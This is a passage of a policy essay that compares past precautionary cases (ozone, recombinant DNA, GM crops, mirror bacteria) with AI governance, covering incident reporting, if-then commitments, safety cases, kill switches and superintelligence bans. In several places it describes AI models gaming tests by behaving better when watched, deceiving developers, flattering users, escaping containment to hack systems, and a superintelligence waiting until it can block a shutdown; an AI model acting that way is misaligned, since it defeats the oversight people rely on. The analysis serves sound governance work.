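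The environmental institute IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) treats the treaty as a spectacular success for precaution. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, thought the world had escaped by "good fortune rather than good judgement". Both views are partly right. Governments did restrict CFCs, a profitable product, before anyone could show that they had injured people. But Mégie (2006) stresses that international rules came only in the mid-1980s, although scientists had raised the issue in the early 1970s. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the delay still matters, and scientists expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level only in about 2066.

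The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, gave another reason to credit luck. Bromine destroys ozone much more efficiently than chlorine. If manufacturers had happened to base their coolants on bromine instead of chlorine, Crutzen said, there could have been an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, before anyone was prepared.

### Recombinant DNA

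In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg put the experiment off. In a letter published in July 1974, he and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments that most worried the signatories.

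About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous, and to keep postponing a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar rules in 1976. James Watson later regretted signing the letter and thought the fears were exaggerated. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought the rules were far too weak, and wrote that "you cannot recall a new form of life".

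NIH scientists then tested the fear by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, under the strictest containment, and giving the bacteria to mice. In 1979 they reported that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH had begun relaxing its rules by then, and in the early 1980s it exempted most experiments. American regulators approved human insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982, so the early caution delayed some laboratories by a few years but did not stop the field.

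The absence of accidents under the strict rules is weak evidence that the original fears were too great, since the rules may have prevented accidents. The decades after the NIH relaxed its rules are better evidence. Asilomar also suggests that an early rule need not be permanent if researchers do the experiments that could justify loosening it. Tests of AI models may be less reliable than those experiments, because a model might recognise a test and behave better during it, which a bacterium cannot do.

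### Genetically modified crops

The United States and Europe made opposite choices about genetically modified (GM) crops. American farmers began planting GM maize and soya on a large scale in 1996. The European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, because several governments wanted stricter rules first and campaigners argued that nobody knew the long-term effects. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that this halt had caused undue delay in the approval process.

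In 2016, after GM crops had been in use for two decades, the US National Academies reported that they had found no evidence that GM foods were less safe than other foods. The economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim reviewed 147 studies in 2014 and found that, on average, GM crops had raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37%. Yields rose more in poorer countries, so European farmers probably lost less by waiting than these averages suggest.

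The most serious accusation concerns Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because approval was delayed. But they assumed the rice was available from about 2000, and breeders were still struggling with its yields more than ten years later, so regulation can account for only part of that loss.

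GM crops did bring one unwelcome surprise. Scientists at Monsanto argued in 1997 that weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance to glyphosate, the herbicide that many GM crops tolerate, but resistant weeds have since become a major problem for farmers. The resistance evolved because many farmers sprayed glyphosate over large areas of land, so a long delay to test whether the food was safe would not have revealed the problem.

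Some people still reject the view that Europe was too cautious. The Nature Institute quotes a warning from the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume that weak risk assessment standards could make GM crops another "late lessons case in the making". The National Academies' 2016 findings make this look less likely for human health.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, and all known life uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has built, would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars. Biologists were enthusiastic when the idea was new, partly because they expected such organisms to be safely cut off from other life, according to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*.

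That separation later came to look like the main danger. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and 35 colleagues warned against mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life*. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror germ. *Microbial Primer* explains that the bacteria would then have warmth, nutrients and little to stop them growing in an infected body, so even a species that makes no toxins could be extremely dangerous. Many animals and plants would face the same danger. No laboratory's containment is perfect, and bacteria that escaped might have no natural predators.

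Two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology they were now warning against. They expected it to be at least a decade away. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates 10 to 30 years. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports the group's position that nobody should create mirror life unless new data dispel the concerns.

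Society has given up little so far by not building mirror bacteria, because nobody was close to making one. In the long run, it might miss out on industrial microbes that other organisms could not infect, and on some insight into why life has the handedness it does. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* points out that most of the discussion has been about the dangers. Scientists can still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines, without making an organism.

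*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing mirror life is proving difficult, although almost everyone agrees on the aim. Some scientists want to ban or heavily restrict the research, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026). Research on mirror medicines shares many early steps with research towards a mirror organism, so somebody has to decide at which step to stop. If scientists do hold back, nobody may ever know for certain whether the warnings about mirror life were right.

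### How often warnings prove false

In every case in the European Environment Agency's first volume, people ignored a warning that proved right, so the cases can't show how often early warnings are right. The editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation, most of them from a handful of works. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had imposed some measure and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. They judged the evidence by consulting reviews by international scientific bodies first, then national ones, and then journal articles, and found that only four of the 88 cases were false alarms.

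| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| People raised an alarm but regulators did not act | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

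The other three false alarms concerned irradiated food, a disease of maize and swine flu. In 1976 a new strain of flu killed an American soldier, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but senior officials thought distributing it would then take too long. The epidemic never came, and the government stopped vaccinating after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because it seemed to cause a rare neurological disease in roughly one recipient in 100,000 to 200,000.

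Including the lawsuits that followed, the programme cost about $220 million. A flu epidemic in 1957 had cost the country $7 billion. In purely financial terms, and assuming the vaccine would have prevented all the damage, the programme was worth paying for if the chance of another such epidemic was above about 3%. Hansen and Tickner therefore think the decision may have been reasonable even though the alarm was false.

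Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their figures don't support so strong a conclusion. If half of the 32 unsettled cases eventually prove harmless, there will be 20 false alarms and 44 real risks. A commentary published by Cambridge Network objected that "high confidence" was the reviewers' own judgement, and that their definition of a false alarm leaves out scares that did harm without any regulation. The MMR scare, for instance, led some British parents to refuse a useful vaccine. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might have sorted the cases differently.

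The review also started from complaints about regulation, not from a complete list of early warnings, so it cannot show what share of warnings prove right. It still weakens the critics' argument, because they had every reason to choose their best examples, and nearly a third of those turned out to be real dangers, including damage to the ozone layer.

### The comparisons in the California report

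Governor Newsom set up an expert group after vetoing SB 1047. In the group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that governments can act on theory and simulation as well as on harm that has already happened. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

Bommasani and colleagues first draw a comparison with the internet, whose early designers assumed a small community of users who trusted one another. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a program that was meant to count the machines online. It spread out of his control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. Researchers had pointed out security weaknesses long before, but governments reacted to individual incidents and did not change the basic design. By the time the internet became a commercial network,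 its security flaws were too deeply embedded to remove easily. Bommasani and colleagues infer that early design choices are hard to change later and that governments have limited time to influence them.

Their other two main cases concern companies that hid what they knew. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they publicly cast doubt on the evidence. Researchers at ExxonMobil forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company called such forecasts speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that AI companies should disclose what they know about risks and let independent experts check it. They stress that they are not accusing AI companies of having the same motives.

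Bommasani and colleagues also describe three successes, in which pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts made people safer without ruining an industry. The United States required seat belts in new cars in 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern type, and the belts have since saved more than 8,900 lives a year. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that AI changes far faster than cars did, and that a person can choose to wear a seat belt but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society.

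None of these six cases is about early regulation that proved to be a mistake, so they are open to the same objection as the European Environment Agency's first volume. Tobacco and oil are also poor analogies for unforeseen properties, because disclosure reveals what a company knows, and a developer cannot disclose a property it has not discovered. Disclosure would still help with the more immediate problem of evidence that exists but is not public. When METR reviewed Anthropic's work on automating AI research, most of the evidence it found informative never reached the public.

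### How far the comparisons apply to superintelligence

Asbestos and CFCs caused harm slowly. Doctors could count the people asbestos had made sick, scientists could measure the ozone lost to CFCs, and neither material could do anything to stop governments once they decided to act. Even after the worst delay, over asbestos, societies could still ban it and compensate some of the victims.

Some effects of an obedient superintelligence could follow this pattern. If firms replaced their workers over several years, the losses would show up in employment figures and tax receipts, and governments could respond as they did to CFCs, with modest measures that they tighten as evidence comes in. But if Irving is right that superintelligence may be two to three years away, they would have to act much faster than they did on ozone, when thirteen years passed between the prediction and the treaty.

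The comparison with earlier technologies fails for a system that could take control from people. Its harm might come suddenly, and it might deliberately behave well until then. The Morris worm escaped its maker's control, but it did not plan or try to outwit the people removing it, and they had largely succeeded within days.

Mirror bacteria are the closest match to superintelligence. They do not exist yet, the warning about them rests on theory and on studies of their parts, and nobody could recall them once they had spread. The case also shows that scientists can decide against building something before it has hurt anyone. But few people badly want a mirror bacterium, whereas several companies have staked their future on building superintelligence and expect enormous benefits from it. Experts also agree far more about mirror bacteria than about superintelligence. Finally, researchers can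 study how immune systems react to mirror molecules without making anything that can reproduce, but it is less clear which parts of a superintelligence they could study safely in the same way.

Optimists can reasonably cite recombinant DNA. Leading scientists feared the modified organisms, which could multiply and spread, but they turned out to be mostly harmless and very useful. The scientists learned this by moving in small steps, containing each experiment and postponing the most worrying ones. An AI developer that made a large jump in capability without comparable containment would not be following their example. GM crops are a weaker guide to the danger, but they show how people can lose real benefits while regulators wait for reassurance about a harm that never appears.

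None of these histories includes a harm that society could not recover from. This is weak evidence that such harms are rare, because if an earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. Gee and Greenberg describe a similar mistake at British asbestos plants in the 1980s, where workers pointed to the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party as proof that the dust was safe, without counting the workers it had killed.

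## Which precautions work against a danger nobody has described?

Early dust control in asbestos factories would have prevented even the cancers that nobody expected, while a rule that only required doctors to look for scarred lungs would have missed them. Precautions against superintelligence should likewise help even if the harmful property is one that nobody has listed.

Much AI law lists the dangers it covers. SB 53, the narrower California law that followed the vetoed SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that build the most capable models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. As enacted, it covers foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction,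 committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. Evading control is broad enough to include many plans that nobody has imagined. But if a thousand firms used an obedient system to replace their workers, the damage would fall outside the definition, however large. SB 53 lacks the general clause in SB 1047 that covered other harms of comparable severity.

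The European Union's rules for general-purpose models cover unknown dangers somewhat better. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which names four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also search for other risks that could affect society as a whole, though they can search only where they think to look.

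It also matters which models a company applies the rules to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company follows the Californian and EU rules. OpenAI's risk assessments cover released models, but they cover internally used models only in some cases, and then for risks that come from getting around oversight. An unlisted property could easily appear first in a model that only the company's staff use.

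### Rules on substance and rules on process

Regulators can start collecting information about a danger before they know what it is. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient, for example, is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule.

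A regulator needs some reason to think an ingredient harmful before banning it, but can require ingredient labels without one, and the labels may later help researchers discover which ingredients do harm. Casper and colleagues therefore argue that ignorance is a reason to adopt process rules, such as labeling requirements, now. They accept that it can also be a legitimate reason, though not always a decisive one, to postpone substantive rules such as bans.

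"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 policies that would produce evidence. Governments could set up institutes to study risks and test models, and require developers to register their most capable models even if they never release them. Developers would also have to document what each model is for, how much computing power they use, how they protect their models from theft and whether they have a procedure for shutting one down. They would assess risks themselves, let outsiders do the same, monitor models after release and report serious incidents. The list also includes protection for whistleblowers and labels on AI-generated content.

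Casper and colleagues found that in February 2025 the EU had nine of the 15 policies in full and five in part, while the United States had only a research institute and two partial proposals. State laws have since filled some of these gaps. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

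Casper and colleagues consider all 15 policies independent of any particular risk, but some fit that description better than others. Registration and incident reporting work whatever the danger is. A risk assessment covers only what the assessors think to assess, and labels on AI-generated content address a problem people already know about.

Companies have little reason to produce this evidence unless they are required to. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, because an engineer's email about a possible fault can help someone who later sues. A duty to document risks removes the advantage of staying silent. Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare a developer's documents with those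 of its competitors, so that careless paperwork would become a legal risk. None of the seven jurisdictions they studied allowed this.

Casper and colleagues expect two objections to process rules. The first is that developers may find the rules burdensome, but the largest companies have already promised to do much of what they require. The second is that process rules may lead to stricter ones later. They reply that this would happen only if the new evidence persuaded policymakers, and that a democratic society does not need protection from information.

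They also defend thresholds based on computing power or cost, at least for process rules, because a company wrongly covered by one only has to do some unnecessary paperwork. This overlooks the opposite mistake, in which a threshold misses a dangerous model and the government learns nothing about it. The Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its R1 system, a small fraction of SB 1047's $100 million minimum. A regulator should therefore be able to change the threshold without waiting for a new law.

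Process rules have a more basic limit, which is that they only produce knowledge, and someone else has to act on it. If the first sign of a property is an irreversible catastrophe, even perfect reports will come too late.

### Noticing something that nobody was looking for

Incident reporting can reveal a danger nobody has described if the reports go to one place. Suppose each of five developers sees an average of one case a year of the same strange behaviour, and people recognise a pattern only after three cases. If the cases arise independently, each developer has an 8% chance of seeing three or more in a year, and there is a 34% chance that at least one of the five will. An office that receives all five developers' reports has an 88% chance of seeing three or more.

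This works only if developers report things that seem minor. Under SB 53 they have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it threatens lives. But to count as critical, an incident mostly has to involve death, injury or one of the catastrophes the law lists. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers do not have to report a harmless oddity, although an unforeseen property may well first appear as one.

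Employees may notice unforeseen properties before anyone else. California's SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, but only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing such risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. This restriction is poorly suited to unforeseen properties, because someone working on billing software or customer support could also discover one.

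Other California law protects anyone who reports a crime or a breach of regulations, but a new danger may not break any law. Winter and Bullock (2026) write in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for AI, that releasing a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview without warning would probably have been legal. They support a bill in Congress that would protect employees who tell the government about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody has broken the law. American railway workers already have similar protection. The word "specific" could still exclude some useful warnings, such as the one from OpenAI's expert testers before the release of its flattering version of GPT-4o, when they could say only that the model felt slightly off.

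Outside evaluators can also find what a developer has missed, but this depends on what they are free to examine. Winter and Bullock want auditors to check both whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. An auditor who checks only whether the company follows the plan will miss the dangers the plan leaves out. Researchers who choose their own questions are more likely to find a property nobody has listed, as Betley's group did when it found emergent misalignment while studying something else.

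Researchers often have to get around a model's safeguards to measure how dangerous it is. Developers' terms of service usually forbid this, so researchers could lose access or face legal action. In 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for good-faith research to be protected, similar to how US law protects some cybersecurity research. Formal auditing has more industry support. OpenAI has backed California bills to create a system of independent safety assessments and set standards for AI auditors.

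Outside testing can itself cause an incident. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that an independent testing company had misconfigured the test. Evaluators of more capable models will need containment at least as good as the developer's.

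### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution if a model shows a stated capability. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for hacking ability. People who disagree about whether a capability will ever appear can still agree on what to do if it does, and developers can put off the expense of most precautions until then. California's SB 53 gives some of these promises legal force. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each failure to follow it.

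In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company's chief executive had called its first model in the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

An if-then commitment about hacking takes effect only when a test shows hacking ability, and developers can't write a test for a capability they haven't imagined. GPT-4o's flattery, emergent misalignment and the spread of cheating through Vaid's teams of agents would not have crossed a threshold for hacking or biological weapons. Thresholds also go out of date. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, and The Next Web reports that many of the old thresholds dated from 2023.

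Defenders of if-then commitments can reply that the trigger need not be a particular capability. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that certain patterns of incidents should also automatically set off precautions such as closer human oversight, independent review or suspension. Several unexplained break-ins would then trigger them, even if nobody had predicted that a model would attempt a break-in.

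Rapid progress is another possible trigger. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that governments should reconsider their plans if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI does more than half of AI research. They also want monitoring that can detect sudden jumps, since yearly assessments may be too slow. But AI companies are best placed to measure how much of their research AI does, and they may not want to publish a figure that could lead to regulation.

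A still more general signal is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the *n* tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*).

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold at which they must show that their safeguards are adequate. OpenAI did not specify the threshold. Perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting text, from 10 if it gives every correct token a probability of one in ten to 5 if it gives each a probability of one in five.

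Perplexity can be measured without a list of dangers, but it is a very weak guide to what a model can do. A model can improve smoothly at predicting text or at single steps while its success at a whole task jumps suddenly, as in the example of the ten-step attack. Perplexity also does not measure how much a model gains from using more computing power while it answers.

General triggers produce more false alarms too. Suppose a company investigates whenever a new model beats its forecast on any of 200 tests by a margin that chance alone would produce 1% of the time. If the tests are independent, an ordinary model has a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, chance of setting off at least one alarm. Reducing that to about 5% would require a margin that chance produces only once in about 4,000 tests, and the company would then miss smaller surprises. A company can investigate an average of two false alarms per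 model, but it could not stop all its work for each of them. General triggers are therefore better suited to starting an investigation or a brief halt, with more disruptive precautions depending on what people find.

Somebody also has to decide whether an incident has been explained. Explanations can change, and Anthropic revised its account of why its break-ins had happened. A company that can cancel an alarm by explaining the incident itself will be tempted to accept a convenient explanation. An outside body could decide instead, or the precaution could stay in force until the company has tested its explanation.

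General and specific triggers can work together. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, gives two reasons for slowing down. One is the attack on Hugging Face, which was a surprise. The other is early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking, a threshold already on the company's list. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned training run of that kind while it strengthened its safeguards.

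### Safety cases

If-then commitments let work continue until a test detects a danger. A safety case instead requires the developer to argue from evidence that the system is safe enough before going ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any major training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release.

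Whether a safety case covers unlisted dangers depends on how the developer argues. If it shows only that the model cannot cause any of ten known dangers, it does not cover an eleventh. A developer could instead argue that the model cannot get out of a sealed computer system, whatever it tries to do. That argument covers goals nobody has imagined, but it assumes that people have thought of every route out. Claude's break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests show how that assumption can fail.

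OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. An aircraft maker can use decades of evidence about how metal and engines fail, but a developer has no such record for a model more capable than any before it. METR's doubts about the methods in Anthropic's risk report reflect the same difficulty. Safety cases still have the advantage of making missing evidence a reason to hold back. People must still decide how strong the argument has to be and who judges it.

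### Stopping a system and limiting the damage

People can switch off an AI model without understanding what is wrong with it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks all the work models do on the company's research infrastructure. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops output if the system itself fails, so an unforeseen fault in it should stop the models too.

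A weak signal can justify halting a job because a halt is easy to reverse. Suppose stopping a job wrongly wastes $100,000 of computing time, while letting a serious problem continue would do $100 million of damage. Stopping is then worthwhile if the probability of a serious problem is above 0.1/(0.1 + 100), or about 0.1%. eWeek reports that OpenAI halts a process if nobody clears an alert within 30 minutes. This is an if-then rule triggered by an unexplained signal, so nobody has to be sure enough to stop the process themselves.

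Most of the delay comes before the decision. If staff use the full 30 minutes, making the switch twice as fast saves about 18 seconds, while halving the time allowed for an alert saves 15 minutes. A fast switch is also useless without an alert, as OpenAI's slow discovery of the attack on Hugging Face showed.

OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act. This could reveal a plan that nobody thought to test for, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that such reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives. The monitoring also requires about 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web.

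Control Room can stop only what runs on OpenAI's own machines, so it could not stop a copy of a model that had escaped to someone else's computers, or undo what a model had already done outside. A halt within 35 seconds also would not help against what Russell fears, a superintelligence that behaves well until it can prevent the halt. Lawmakers in Washington are trying to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, which would face the same limits.

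Society can also protect the things an AI system might attack or misuse. Fixing flaws in important software makes it safer against any attacker, human or AI. Companies that sell biological materials can check their customers, which makes a biological weapon harder to build whether the design came from a person or from a model that nobody knew could produce one. These measures don't require anyone to predict what AI will be able to do, though people still have to guess which targets need protection. They would not have reduced GPT-4o's flattery, because the harm came from the product itself.

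### Building capacity before deciding how to use it

All these measures need people who can interpret reports, test models and act on what they find. Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while they build this capacity. They call the strategy radical optionality because it applies the idea of option value to government.

Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions. AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution might arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. It will have military uses, so governments will eventually have to oversee it. Building the capacity to oversee it takes years. A reader who doubts the ten-year estimate can still accept much of the argument, since the time needed to build that capacity matters whenever the arrival date is unknown.

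Several of Winter and Bullock's measures resemble Casper's process rules. For example, a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to email the government every few months about safety tests and security. To make the government itself more capable, they also want higher pay for AI experts, a reserve of specialists for emergencies, and secure channels for sharing information between agencies and with allied countries. Britain already gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little.

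They also want Congress not to block state laws until it has something to replace them. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a larger bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a new draft federal law under discussion, not yet formally introduced, that would override for three years state rules on how companies develop AI models. Unlike the 2025 ban, it would set up a federal framework at the same time.

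Governments can act with powers they already have, as California did. In September, Governor Newsom responded to alarm over AI incidents by ordering new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two months later, his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. A governor can issue an order faster than a legislature can pass a law, but the September order still came about two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

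The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on it. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, the other 5% justifies its cost a thousand times over. Whether it does depends on how much the measure achieves when it works. Suppose a $10 billion programme has a 5% chance of working. If success would cut the probability of a $100 trillion loss by one percentage point, the programme is worth 0.05 × 0.01 × $100 trillion, or $50 billion, and governments should pay for it. If success would cut the probability by only a tenth of a point, it is worth $5 billion, half its cost. The argument supports much larger budgets than governments have today, but officials would still have to choose between programmes. Political capital is scarcer than money, and a government that uses it on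 hiring reform may have less left for a law it later needs.

The more troubling objection is that officials who have the means to regulate may do so too early, or use their powers to punish opponents. Winter and Bullock take this seriously, and accuse the US Department of War of using powers meant for foreign enemies and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They answer that testing models, protecting whistleblowers and hiring experts give a government little power to threaten its citizens, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They also suggest that officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

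For the same reason, Winter and Bullock do not propose a large expansion of emergency powers. This makes their strategy harder for a bad government to abuse, but it also weakens protection against a sudden danger, because well-informed experts could recognise an unforeseen property within days and then wait months for a legislature to let anyone act on it. A narrow power to halt a particular system for a week or two would partly address this weakness. A court would review the order, and the power would expire unless legislators renewed it. Such a power would be hard to design well during an emergency, so governments that want one should decide beforehand who may use it and on what grounds.

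## Should superintelligence be slowed or forbidden until it is understood?

Incident reports and off switches let companies keep building more capable AI. Some people want companies to stop before they reach superintelligence, or at least approach it more slowly, until researchers understand it better. By September 2026, there were bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

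### A ban with conditions

A conditional prohibition is a ban that lasts until stated conditions are met. The best-known such proposal is the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed it.

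*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the first people to sign the call, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, President Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and several religious leaders. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That description is fair if developers can meet the conditions within a few years, but the proposal is a permanent ban if they never can.

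The signatories did not specify who would judge whether the conditions had been met. Scientific consensus could mean a vote of researchers, the finding of an international panel or the opinion of a government's own advisers. Many of the people who know frontier models best work for companies that want to build superintelligence, so somebody would have to decide whether their opinions count. Scientists could also agree that a safe method exists but doubt that every developer will use it, and then there would be no consensus that it "will be done safely". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more. If consensus means that nine in ten experts are satisfied, a minority of that size could keep the ban in force.

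Public support is easier to measure, but the result depends on the question and on which countries' citizens are counted. In an American poll that the institute released with the Statement, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll doesn't show this, because that 95% may include people who are undecided or would accept a race under some rules.

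Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asks how anyone could prove a superintelligence safe without first building one. He thinks a ban would therefore require an official institution to build it, run by governments that already control armies and police. The Marketing AI Institute quotes him calling this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly warns that international limits tend to concentrate power, especially if they exempt approved projects.

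Ball's objection is strongest against a demand for proof. Engineers can agree that a bridge will stand before anyone drives over it because they have a well-tested theory of how bridges carry weight. Researchers might one day have such a theory of AI, but they don't now, so the first condition could take a very long time to meet. Senator Bernie Sanders avoids the problem by dropping the conditions. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on September 3, 2026, he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and renewed his call for a pause on advanced AI. A later Congress could repeal such a law, but it would have no stated standard for deciding when.

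### Miotti's case for a treaty

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, thinks governments already know enough to act. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), Miotti urged them to prohibit superintelligence "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

Miotti makes his fullest argument in a June essay, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). He argues that developers grow AI systems from data without knowing how the systems work inside, and cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens in a model. He also argues that abilities are improving much faster than research on control, and he sees no technical solution in sight. Even if someone found one, he writes, another company or country could rush ahead without using it.

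That last point is a good reason for governments to be involved even if safety research succeeds. By itself, though, it supports a law that requires every developer to use the solution, which is much less restrictive than a ban. The case for a ban depends on Miotti's claim that no solution is near.

Miotti thinks governments could enforce a treaty against superintelligence because advanced AI needs a large and visible industry. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines TSMC needs, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the chips. The data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Countries in the treaty would forbid superintelligence at home and use export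 controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter anyone outside the treaty from building it.

Miotti compares this with the control of nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945. But several countries, including India, Pakistan and North Korea, have acquired nuclear weapons since the 1968 treaty against their spread. The world has survived those failures. If he is right about superintelligence, a single failure could be fatal, so his treaty would have to work much better than the nuclear one.

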